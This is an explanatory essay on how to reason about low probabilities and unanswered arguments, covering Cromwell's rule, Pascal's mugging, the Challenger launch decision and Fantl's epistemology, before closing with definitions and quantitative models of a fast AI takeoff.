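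They were right to ask for a reason, but I think physicists had more to offer than this suggests. A mistake in the paper by Giddings and Mangano wouldn't by itself mean that the LHC could make a dangerous black hole. On current theory, the LHC can't make any black holes unless space has extra dimensions, and a black hole would still have to survive and grow quickly. It seems reasonable to put the chance of all this well below 0.15%, even for someone who no longer trusts the paper. But nobody could reasonably use the smallest number that came up in the debate. Johnson reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which was the chance, assuming the argument was correct, that a certain white dwarf would have survived if such black holes were dangerous.

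### Why not zero?

CERN went further in public. Its chief science officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN's officials were told to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small. Engelen worried that the public misunderstands "not identical to zero". Quantum mechanics also allows a tiny chance that a pen will fall through a table, but nobody has ever seen it happen.

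Zero is a bad credence. The statistician Dennis Lindley named a rule against it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, you should never give an event a probability of 0 unless logic rules it out, or 1 unless logic guarantees it. By Bayes' theorem, if the prior odds are zero, the posterior odds are zero too, whatever the likelihood ratio. Lindley suggested giving even the theory that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million, since otherwise astronauts could come back with samples of the cheese and you would still not believe them.

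Cromwell's rule is a very weak constraint, because a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ satisfies it. You can test whether your credence is that low by imagining evidence against you. If a detector that gives a false alarm once in a million times reports a dangerous black hole at the LHC, a physicist who started at 10⁻⁴⁰ should move to about 10⁻³⁴ and remain unworried. Even after six such detectors have independently raised the alarm, the physicist should put the chance of danger at only about 1 in 10,000, so anyone who would be frightened sooner did not have a credence of 10⁻⁴⁰ to begin with.

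### Does every absurd claim get a minimum credence?

Suppose every argument has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If that meant no claim should get a credence below 1 in 1,000, anyone with a silly theory could demand at least that much credence for it.

This mistake comes from forgetting half of the formula for the minimum credence, which is the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance that the claim is true if it does. In the case of the engineer and the unread design for a perpetual motion machine, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that energy isn't always conserved. The inventor would still have to have found the exception and built a machine that uses it. If the chance of that is also 1 in 1,000, the engineer's credence should be one in a million, or 0.0001%, which is far below 0.02%.

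The leftover probability also has to be divided among competing absurd claims. Suppose you think there's a 1% chance that the scientific account of the universe's origin is badly wrong. If there are 1,000 mutually exclusive creation stories that could replace it, their average probability is at most 0.001%. The average is lower if the truth might be something nobody has thought of.

A related worry is that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to.

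This reply is easy to abuse by inventing rivals. The number of alternatives only matters if nothing favors one over the others. More than 100 million Americans are eligible to be president, but a major party's nominee has a much higher chance of winning than 1 in 100 million. Broad forecasts also have few rivals. If the argument against a fast AI takeoff fails, the main alternatives are a slower takeoff and none at all, so a doubter can't treat fast takeoff as one of a thousand equally strange possibilities.

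### Do high stakes call for a higher credence?

Some people think a low credence needs a better justification when being wrong would be a disaster. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before was freezing, and Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' O-ring seals, argued for hours that it was too cold to launch. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected, one of whom asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April.

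NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 0.025% on the managers' figure and 22% on the engineers' figure, which is about 900 times higher.

Price applies the principle to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". Many leading AI researchers have raised these concerns, and Price thinks *Nature* can't have had the expertise to reject them with enough certainty. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, which Price offers as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from AI that threatens the whole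 species. Anyone who dismisses the concerns therefore needs to be extremely certain and has the heavier burden of proof. Price compares this to a criminal trial, where the prosecution has the heavier burden because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

I think the comparison shows that the principle is about how to act rather than what to believe. A juror who thinks the defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, and will still think guilt is 80% likely afterwards. An emergency doctor who keeps a patient in overnight because of a 2% chance of a heart attack doesn't need to raise that estimate. The stakes change what the juror and the doctor should do, but their credences depend on the evidence, because the stakes don't make guilt or a heart attack any more or less likely.

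Spending $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1 million is worth it, on average, if the loss has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. If the loss would be $1 billion, the chance only has to exceed 1 in a million. Someone with a credence of 1 in 10,000 should therefore take the precaution only against the $1 billion loss.

High stakes are also a reason to check a credence more carefully. Ord and colleagues note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths is worth investigating, whereas the same chance of a house fire isn't. Any resulting change in the credence, up or down, comes from the new evidence rather than from the stakes.

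So if *Nature*'s editors had a low credence in an AI catastrophe, Price's principle doesn't show that it was too low, only that it wasn't enough to justify telling people to stop discussing the subject. We also can't use the principle to decide how to divide attention between a possible catastrophe and the harms that AI already causes, which was the editors' concern. Price thinks we should care about both.

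The two kinds of mistake can occur together. NASA's managers should have taken the engineers' warning much more seriously because lives were at stake, but a manager who believed the 1 in 100,000 estimate could have accepted Price's principle and launched anyway. To see that the estimate was wrong, the manager needed to ask how reliable the reasoning behind it was, and that question would have been just as relevant for an uncrewed flight.

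### Pascal's mugging

If the credence needed to act on a claim keeps falling as the stakes rise, someone can always meet it by claiming higher stakes. Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if you multiply the number of deaths by their probability, the threat seems to outweigh everything else you care about.

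It would help if the probability shrank as fast as the threat grew, but one mathematical version of Occam's razor doesn't ensure this. It halves a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. This makes magic powers very improbable, but the stranger can make the threat vastly bigger while hardly lengthening the program, because a short formula can define a number with far more digits than there are atoms in the universe.

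*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with manageable numbers. The mugger offers Blaise Pascal a deal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, worth one happy day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, so the offer is worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

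Pascal's mistake may be to assign the same probability to every promise, however extravagant. Earlier in the dialogue he is more careful, and thinks the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan (2023) let their Pascal apply the same reasoning to promises of magic. He sets the probability of getting *x* happy days below 1 in *x* million, so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger then makes a more elaborate offer that defeats this formula. When Pascal switches to a formula in which the probabilities shrink even faster, the mugger complains that he is choosing formulas just to get the answer he wants.

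Hiller and Hasan prefer a different solution, based on the old objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. The mugger draws Pascal's attention to one tiny chance of a huge reward, but there are many others that nobody has mentioned, including the chance that some other being will reward him just as generously for keeping his wallet. If these chances are symmetrical, Pascal can discount the mugger's offer. The same reasoning allows us to drop pencils, but it stops working once there is real evidence on one side. Boisjoly had data about cold seals, and nobody had comparable data suggesting that *delaying* the launch would kill the crew.

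Another option is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold, but this has serious drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas) shows that every theory has at least one of three unpleasant features: it requires giving up any sure thing, however good, for a minuscule chance of something enormously better; it permits passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or it implies that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that if people refuse the minuscule chances, their choices will depend on irrelevant facts, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

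There is no agreed solution to Pascal's mugging, but few real disputes need one. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely take precautions against one-in-a-million risks. You probably wear a seat belt on short drives that have less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing you. Governments spend large sums studying asteroid impacts. The largest impacts have a probability of roughly one in a billion per year, a figure that isn't made up on the spot like Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion.

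Enormous stakes can be realistic even when the claimed probability of affecting them is not. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger shows Pascal published estimates that ten quadrillion people could exist in the future if humanity doesn't go extinct. Pascal can accept these estimates and still question whether handing over his wallet would make extinction less likely.

Price thinks Pascal's mugging isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 2% chance therefore can't dismiss the people who worry about it as muggers. That would take a credence closer to Pascal's one in 10 quadrillion. To get that low, the doubter would need an argument with less than a one in 100 trillion chance of being wrong, even if fast takeoff would have only a 1% chance without the argument.

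## Must you find the flaw in an argument before rejecting its conclusion?

Suppose the engineer who threw away the forty-page design for a perpetual motion machine retrieves it and spends a day reading it. Every step looks right, and the engineer can't find the mistake. Few people would say the engineer should now expect the machine to work, but many would expect an economist to revise their own forecast if they couldn't answer a forty-page argument against it.

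Fantl calls an argument "apparently flawless" when someone has spent a reasonable amount of time on it, finds every step compelling, and has at most a vague hunch about what could be wrong. The label describes how the argument looks to that person, so the argument can still be bad.

### The case for having to answer

A convincing case is usually easier to make for a true claim than for a false one, so an argument you can't answer is some evidence for its conclusion. The philosopher Scott Aikin, whom Fantl quotes, goes further and holds that people are justified in a belief only if they can answer the existing arguments against it.

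This also seems fair. Fantl imagines giving an argument to someone who finds every step plausible, suggests a few possible weak points, accepts the answers, and then says, in effect, "I just don't buy it." Most of us would find this infuriating, although Fantl admits he is much more comfortable with it when he is the one rejecting the argument.

Another reason is that people judge unwelcome arguments more harshly than welcome ones. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Each side accepted the evidence that supported its view at face value and criticized the rest. Both sides then said they were more convinced than before.

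In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly points out that people in experiments on belief polarization thought more about the evidence against their views, and many of their criticisms were good, so their resistance may not have been pure stubbornness. Kelly imagines two versions of Cebes, a character in Plato who doubts that humans have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. The first Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake. The second suspects a mistake for the same reason, but then looks unusually hard and finds a word that changes its meaning halfway through. Kelly thinks the second Cebes has done nothing wrong, because the mistake is real and it doesn't matter what made him look for it.

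Someone who always searches for mistakes in unwelcome arguments, and seldom in welcome ones, will over time collect a long list of objections to one side. The same thing happens with explanations. If a state with the death penalty has a low murder rate, a supporter is likely to credit the death penalty and stop there, while an opponent looks for another cause and may well find one. Kelly thinks people who don't know about this tendency can reasonably believe what their evidence supports, but that once they learn about it, they should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favored.

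Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't prove that the argument is bad. Suppose you would find something wrong with 90% of the bad arguments against your view, but also with 60% of the good ones. Then you are only 1.5 times as likely to find a flaw in a bad argument as in a good one.

### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair doesn't seem to help much. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) compared this advice with a more specific instruction in two experiments, which had 150 participants in all. The first was about how people assess new evidence, again on the death penalty. The researchers told some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The second instruction reduced the bias more.

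In the other experiment, participants tested an impression of someone's personality, such as that the person was an extravert. People tend to ask questions that invite evidence for the trait they have in mind, like what the person does to liven up a party. Materials that drew more attention to the opposite trait again worked better than asking participants to be fair, probably because most people already think they are being fair, so the request gives them nothing to do differently.

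The method has also worked outside the laboratory. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less influenced by a suggested number if they first listed reasons why it might be wrong. But later attempts to reduce confirmation bias this way have had inconsistent results.

There is also reason to doubt that mixed evidence polarizes people. In the 1979 study, participants reported how their opinions had changed, which isn't the same as measuring those opinions before and after. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three survey experiments, one of which repeated the 1979 procedure, and found no sign that contrary evidence generally makes people more extreme. But Kelly's advice doesn't depend on polarization, because uneven scrutiny would skew a person's evidence even if opinions didn't polarize.

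A doubter who has found a flaw can use the 1984 instruction to check whether they would reject an argument for their own side because of the same flaw.

### Zeno's paradoxes and Moore's reply

Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that nothing can cross a room. To reach the far wall, you first have to go halfway, then half of the remaining distance, and so on forever. Zeno concluded that you can never get there, because nobody can finish an endless series of tasks. Most people can't say exactly what is wrong with this argument, but it would be absurd for them to start doubting that things move. Even Kelly, who thinks the first Cebes reasons badly, makes an exception for Zeno's contemporaries, who were right to reject the argument although they almost certainly lacked the mathematics to find its flaw.

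The philosopher G. E. Moore used the same idea against scepticism. Bertrand Russell had argued from four main assumptions that we can't know for certain that, for example, there is a pencil in front of us. Moore replied that we do know this, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. He suspected the assumption that reasoning by analogy or induction never gives certain knowledge, but he didn't think his reply depended on picking the right one. He thought it was enough to be more certain of the pencil than of any of Russell's assumptions.

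The reversal is logically sound. A valid argument shows that you can't accept all the premises and reject the conclusion, but it doesn't determine which to give up. Rejecting the conclusion does, however, limit how confident you can be in the premises. Because the premises guarantee the conclusion, it must be at least as probable as all of them being true together. Someone who gives three independent premises 90% each is committed to at least about 73% for the conclusion. To give it 2%, they would have to lower the premises to about 27% each, or reject one of them almost completely. With ten independent premises, lowering each to 67% would be enough.

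A doubter can reject the conclusion of a long argument without knowing where it goes wrong, because moderate doubt about every step is enough. To reject the conclusion of a short argument, a doubter has to think at least one premise is quite improbable, and one who finds all the premises compelling has inconsistent credences. Moore could accept that a premise was improbable because few things are more certain than a pencil in plain view, but forecasters rarely have anything that certain to set against an argument.

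### Fantl's defence of amateurs

A murderer might learn that someone else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer has no idea how they got there, and a jury might find them convincing, but the murderer still knows who did it. Fantl thinks we can similarly keep many controversial beliefs, such as that vaccines don't cause autism, even when we can't find the flaw in an argument against them.

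The murderer has evidence that other people lack, so Fantl needs a further argument for beliefs that remain controversial even when everyone has the same evidence. The argument is that if a claim is controversial, clever people will have tried to argue against it, often using methods that a layperson can't check. So you should expect that there is an argument against your view that you couldn't fault. If you already expected this and were still justified in your belief, coming across such an argument shouldn't impress you much.

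Like the headache that might mean a brain tumour, the argument is weak evidence because you would expect it either way. Fantl puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem. Let M be the claim that an argument is misleading (that is, its conclusion is false), and AF the claim that it is apparently flawless to you:

*P(M given AF) = P(M) × P(AF given M) / P(AF)*

If misleading arguments look flawless to you as often as arguments of that kind do in general, the fraction at the end equals 1, and your confidence that the argument is misleading should not change.

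Fantl therefore claims that being an amateur can help justify rejecting an argument's conclusion without finding the flaw. Fantl has little training in statistics, and so would expect a sophisticated statistical argument for psychic powers to seem flawless whether or not it was any good. A statistician who can't find the mistake can't explain the failure this way, and should be more worried. Fantl thinks this is right, because an outsider watching both would also learn more from the statistician's failure.

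One objection is that amateurs should distrust the arguments for their own views just as much. Fantl replies that someone can be a poor judge of one kind of evidence and a good judge of another. Most people can't evaluate climate data, but they can recognize that the relevant scientists agree, and that is enough for them to know that the climate is warming. If a dissenter then shows them a technical argument that it isn't, they can reasonably give more weight to the scientists' agreement, because they know how to judge that kind of evidence.

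Amateurs can't dismiss everything they don't understand, though. Suppose a surgeon tells you that you've broken your wrist. Your employer sends you to the company doctor, and you notice your X-ray on the desk with a note that reads "No visible fracture." You can't read X-rays, but Fantl agrees that you should become much less sure about the fracture. If the bone were broken, you wouldn't expect such an X-ray to exist. In a long-running public controversy, by contrast, you expect to find persuasive arguments on both sides, so finding them should change your confidence much less.

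### Epistemic learned helplessness

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the amateur's position from experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Alexander had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that historians have the chronology of the ancient world badly wrong and that Venus was once a comet that nearly hit the Earth. The books seemed obviously right until Alexander read the rebuttals, which also seemed obviously right. Velikovsky's defenders then answered the rebuttals, and the cycle continued until Alexander read other cranks, who had equally impressive evidence for theories that contradicted Velikovsky's and each other's.

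Scott Alexander decided to stop letting arguments about ancient history persuade him and to accept what the professors say. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence for its conclusion, and you should stick with your prior. He calls this "epistemic learned helplessness", after experiments in which animals that couldn't escape electric shocks eventually stopped trying. Alexander thinks that, for most people, it is a sensible defence against those who argue persuasively for false claims.

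The policy is only as good as the prior it protects. Someone who grew up believing Velikovsky and adopted the same policy would keep believing him. The policy works for Alexander because historians as a group are fairly reliable about history. A doubter needs some other reason to trust the prior on a question where no group has a good record.

### How often do false conclusions have arguments like this?

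People who disagree about whether you must find the flaw are mostly making different assumptions about how likely you are to come across an apparently flawless argument for a hypothesis if it is false. Suppose someone has a prior of 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, and a 90% chance of coming across such an argument if the hypothesis is true. How far their credence should rise when they come across one depends on how likely that would be if the hypothesis were false.

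| Chance of such an argument if the hypothesis is false | Credence from a 0.02% prior | Credence from a 2% prior | Credence from a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02% | 2% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.06% | 6% | 43% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 16% | 69% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 65% | 96% |

A doubter with a 2% credence in a hypothesis might meet an argument for it that she can't answer. If the chance of this happening is 90% when the hypothesis is true and 30% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 3 and her credence should rise to about 6%. She is still right to think the hypothesis improbable, even without an answer to the argument. If the chance when it is false is only 1%, the ratio is 90 and her credence should rise to about 65%, so staying at 2% without finding a flaw would be unreasonable.

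Alexander's policy of not updating at all belongs in the first row. Fantl thinks amateurs are often in or near that row. But even in the second row the credence triples from 2% to 6%, which matters for some decisions. An amateur who can tell good arguments from bad ones slightly better than chance should raise their credence a little.

The engineer and the economist differ less than they first seemed to. If the engineer starts with a credence of one in a million that the perpetual motion machine works, he can treat the design as very strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, and still end up at only about 1 in 11,000. Few economic forecasts deserve a starting credence that low.

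The number in the first column is hard to estimate, but you can get a rough idea by recalling similar arguments that once convinced you and counting how many you later found to be wrong. You can also look for apparently flawless arguments with incompatible conclusions. If three such arguments each give a different main cause for the same war, at least two of them have false conclusions. Alexander came to distrust arguments about ancient history in this way.

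### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke came up with an argument that seems to let a doubter skip this calculation, and Gilbert Harman first published it in 1973. Suppose you know that Tom stole a library book. Then any evidence that he didn't is misleading, because it points to something false. You shouldn't let misleading evidence change your mind, so you can decide now to ignore any evidence in Tom's favour that turns up later.

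This reasoning is clearly mistaken, and Harman's explanation of why is widely accepted. While you know that Tom stole the book, you also know that any evidence against it would be misleading. But if a witness then says that Tom was abroad that week, you may no longer know that he stole it. In that case you also no longer know that the testimony is misleading, so you can't dismiss it on that ground.

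Kelly adds that ignoring evidence in this way would make your beliefs depend on the order in which you heard the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagreed, you would believe whichever one you consulted first and dismiss the other as misleading, even if you went to the first only because their office was nearer to your home. Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids this. If one argument favours a hypothesis by 9 to 1 and another counts against it by 9 to 1, someone who started at 2% will finish at 2%, whichever argument they hear first.

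Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, nevertheless accepts the dogmatic conclusion for some cases, holding that you should disregard an argument if you know it is misleading. Harman's point doesn't rule this out, because the witness was a surprise, whereas Fantl is thinking of arguments you expected to come across and that leave your knowledge intact.

This principle is of little use to someone with a credence of 2%. They accept a 1 in 50 chance that the hypothesis is true, so they can hardly claim to know that every argument for it is misleading. Philosophers generally hold that you don't *know* a friend's ticket will lose even in a lottery of 5,000, where you can be 99.98% sure that it will. Forecasters who can't find the flaw in an argument can still discount it by as much as the numbers justify, but they aren't entitled to disregard it.

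### What Fantl's critics say

Nathan Ballantyne and Miriam Schleifer McCormick criticized Fantl's book in a 2024 symposium. Ballantyne had already raised a related worry, which Fantl discusses in the book. If you thought carefully about an economic question fifteen years ago, then got a busy job and stopped following it, a quick search now might turn up thousands of articles. Your old reasons still seem fine, but you know that some of the new work challenges them. Ballantyne thinks it is rarely rational to keep your old belief in cases like this. Fantl is more optimistic, and gives the example of Holocaust denial, where a large unread literature shouldn't trouble anyone.

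In the symposium, Ballantyne objects that amateurs can see how lucky they are. An amateur can reason that an expert who found the argument flawless would have to change their mind, so the amateur should too. Ballantyne thinks not having done the work is a poor excuse for staying confident. Fantl replies that the amateur can also reason from the conclusion being false to an expert presumably being able to find the mistake, since the argument was always going to look good to someone who doesn't understand it. Fantl concedes that if the amateur learns that an expert has tried and failed, they may lose their knowledge as well.

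The numbers support Fantl, though they also show what is right about the objection. Suppose false conclusions come with arguments that look flawless to the amateur 30% of the time and to the expert 1% of the time, and that for true conclusions both figures are 90%. Suppose also that any argument that looks flawless to the expert looks flawless to the amateur. The amateur, whose credence is 6%, should then think there is about a 9% chance that the expert would find no flaw either. If the expert finds none, the amateur's credence should rise to 65%; if the expert finds one, it should fall below 6%. The 6% is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the amateur shouldn't move to 65% before asking the expert, but does have a very good reason to ask.

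Ballantyne also doubts that amateurs can trust their sense that something is obviously false, since they haven't trained it on a fair sample of the evidence. Fantl answers that people don't need to be moral philosophers to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that laypeople have other support for beliefs such as that the Earth goes around the sun. These are reasonable examples, but in them the amateur's judgment has been right or experts support it, and a feeling that some new technology is obviously impossible has neither advantage.

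A final problem is that someone who wrongly thinks they know something could use Fantl's principle to ignore a sound argument against it. Fantl compares the principle to the rule that it's safe to pull the trigger if a gun is empty, which is true even though a person who is wrong about the gun may kill someone. The comparison defends the principle's truth, but it also shows how dangerous it would be to rely on it. People check whether guns are empty because they are so often wrong about it, but they have no equally simple way to check whether they know the answer to a controversial question.

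McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more concerned with how we should treat the people who make the arguments. Fantl argues that if you know someone is wrong, you often shouldn't engage with them, because you shouldn't be open to persuasion and can't debate effectively without pretending to be. McCormick thinks this is too pessimistic. Suppose a normally reasonable friend loses their job, spends months at home on social media and starts to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers. You can listen and try to understand what attracted them to it without treating it as possibly true. We deal with other people's misplaced anger or fear in much the same way, and holding back some of what we think isn't necessarily deceptive.

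Fantl agrees that this is possible but thinks it takes unusual charm. The friend thinks they have discovered something important and wants a point-by-point discussion of the evidence, not counselling. They will probably stop listening if you admit that nothing they say could change your mind. If you hide this to keep them listening, you are like an estate agent who doesn't mention that the sellers are avowed Nazis because the buyer might walk away.

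Doubters who use probabilities can mostly avoid this dilemma. If hearing an argument they couldn't fault would raise their credence from 2% to 6%, they can honestly say so and ask for the argument that would be hardest to explain if the hypothesis were false.

### Finding the strongest opposing case

All this assumes the doubter has seen a good version of the argument. Refuting a bad version is easy and tells you very little about the hypothesis.

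You can build a better version yourself by "steelmanning" the argument, which means repairing it before you criticize it, for instance by replacing an outdated statistic or dropping a claim it doesn't need. The main weakness of this method is that you make the repairs with your own assumptions. A sceptical economist who steelmans a religious argument may turn it into a claim about the social benefits of going to church, which leaves out what believers care about. A repaired argument is also weaker evidence than it looks. If you keep fixing an argument until you can't fault it, you can do the same for many false conclusions, so you move up the table from 1% towards 30%.

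The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out Rapoport's rules for criticizing a position in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), adapting ideas from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. The critic first restates the position so clearly and fairly that the opponent wishes they had put it that way. The critic then lists the points on which they agree, especially unusual ones, and says what they have learned from the opponent. The critic may object only after that. The opponent's approval is a good safeguard against the economist's mistake, but the opponent may not know the best argument for their own side, or may approve of a summary because it is flattering.

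Rapoport's own version included working out the conditions under which the opponent would be right. This step is particularly useful for forecasters because it gives anyone who doubts a forecast a list of things to watch for.

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter test, the "ideological Turing test". You answer questions as though you held the opposing view, and people who hold it try to pick you out from a group of genuine believers. It is modelled on Alan Turing's proposal to judge whether a machine can think by whether people can tell its written answers from a human's. It is much harder to fool yourself about whether you passed than about whether you were charitable. But you can pass by sounding like a typical believer, and typical believers often have mediocre reasons. You might copy their vocabulary and favourite examples without learning about a technical argument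 that only a few specialists know. You can also pass without giving the arguments any weight.

Each method can miss the best argument, so it makes sense to ask several knowledgeable believers, as Mill recommended. It may help to ask which argument changed their mind and which they would give up last, because the arguments people use in public are often the easiest to explain.

Believers can also strengthen their case by presenting the most damaging objections to it, as Fantl advises. Working through the objections teaches readers how to judge that kind of evidence, including what a mistake would look like. A reader who has learned this and still can't find a flaw has less reason to blame their own inexperience, and should move further toward the conclusion.

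## What are the strongest arguments for and against a fast AI takeoff?

Someone who gives fast takeoff a 2% chance should first define the term, because the same future can count as fast under one of the best-known definitions and not under another.

### What counts as fast?

The classic definition of takeoff is the time it takes to get from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, to superintelligence, which far exceeds any person. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, complains that both terms are vague. People who expect AGI within a year or two often have a weaker version of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer.

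In a 2018 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that takeoff counts as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At its current growth rate of roughly 3% a year, the economy takes more than 20 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be extraordinary by historical standards.

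Cotra prefers to look at physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI has to automate physical work too, including chipmaking, so the same transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think automated science would speed up progress modestly or only stop it from slowing down.

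A takeoff can meet one of these tests without meeting the others. An AI company's software might go from human level to far beyond it in six months while factories and the wider economy hardly change. That would be a fast takeoff on the classic definition, but it would not yet meet either of the other tests. Someone can therefore give a 30% probability to a takeoff of this kind and 2% to a century's worth of new technology in a year without contradicting themselves.

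### Good's machine and Chalmers's premises

The basic argument for a fast takeoff dates to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes a version in which AI becomes godlike almost instantly once it passes some threshold.

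The philosopher David Chalmers turned the argument into numbered premises in 2010:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI that surpasses humans soon after.
3. If there is AI that surpasses humans, there will be AI that far surpasses them soon after.

It follows that AI will far surpass humans before too long. Each premise has an exception for events that would interrupt the process, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

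The argument is valid, but it doesn't establish a fast takeoff, since Chalmers allows "soon after" to mean decades. The third premise also requires each machine to improve on the last by enough. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, capability grows without limit. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never become more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers supports the premise by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. Whether it does, and how long each generation takes, are empirical questions.

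### A model of the feedback loop

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to answer both questions with numbers. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI is improving AI software, without any extra computing hardware. Their model starts when a company has AI that can fully automate its research. As an example, they imagine the AI replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast.

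From then on the company's computing power stays fixed. Better software gets more thinking out of the same chips, and the extra thinking produces better software. In symbols, let *S* be the level of software, *L* the amount of cognitive labour and *C* the computing power for experiments. Leaving out the constants, software improves at this rate:

*dS/dt = (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)*

The exponent α measures how much labour matters relative to computing power. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find as software gets better. Because *L* rises in proportion to *S* and *C* doesn't change, the percentage growth rate of software is proportional to *S* raised to the power λα − β. The growth rate therefore rises if λα is bigger than β and falls if it is smaller.

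Davidson and Houlden use *r* for the ratio λα/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cognitive labour. If *r* is above 1, a doubling of labour yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, which yields more than one doubling of labour, and progress accelerates.

As an illustration, suppose λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, and that full automation immediately makes software progress eight times faster. The model assumes that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress, so eight years of software progress count as four years of AI progress. Ignoring any limit on how good software can get, the first year would go like this:

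| *r* | Change in the time each doubling takes | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer each time | 1.6 |
| 1 | No change | 4 |
| 1.2 | 3% shorter each time | 5.4 |
| 3.6 | 14% shorter each time | Infinite after about six months |

If doubters show that *r* is below 1, as in the first row, they rule out runaway acceleration, but the initial speed-up can still produce more than a year's worth of progress in the first year. The outcome in the last row is physically impossible, so Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling on software progress and make *r* fall towards zero as software approaches it.

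They base their parameter ranges on surveys of AI researchers, past rates of software progress and a good deal of guesswork. The initial speed-up ranges from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, and *r* ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They put the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point. The effective computing power behind AI, which combines hardware and software gains, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so reaching the ceiling would take 6 to 16 years at the recent rate.

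They then ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. The simulations give about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and a 40% chance that they happen within four months. Three years is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. The chance of at least ten years of progress is about 20% within one year and 10% within four months. Thirty years of progress in one year would take a radically new approach to AI.

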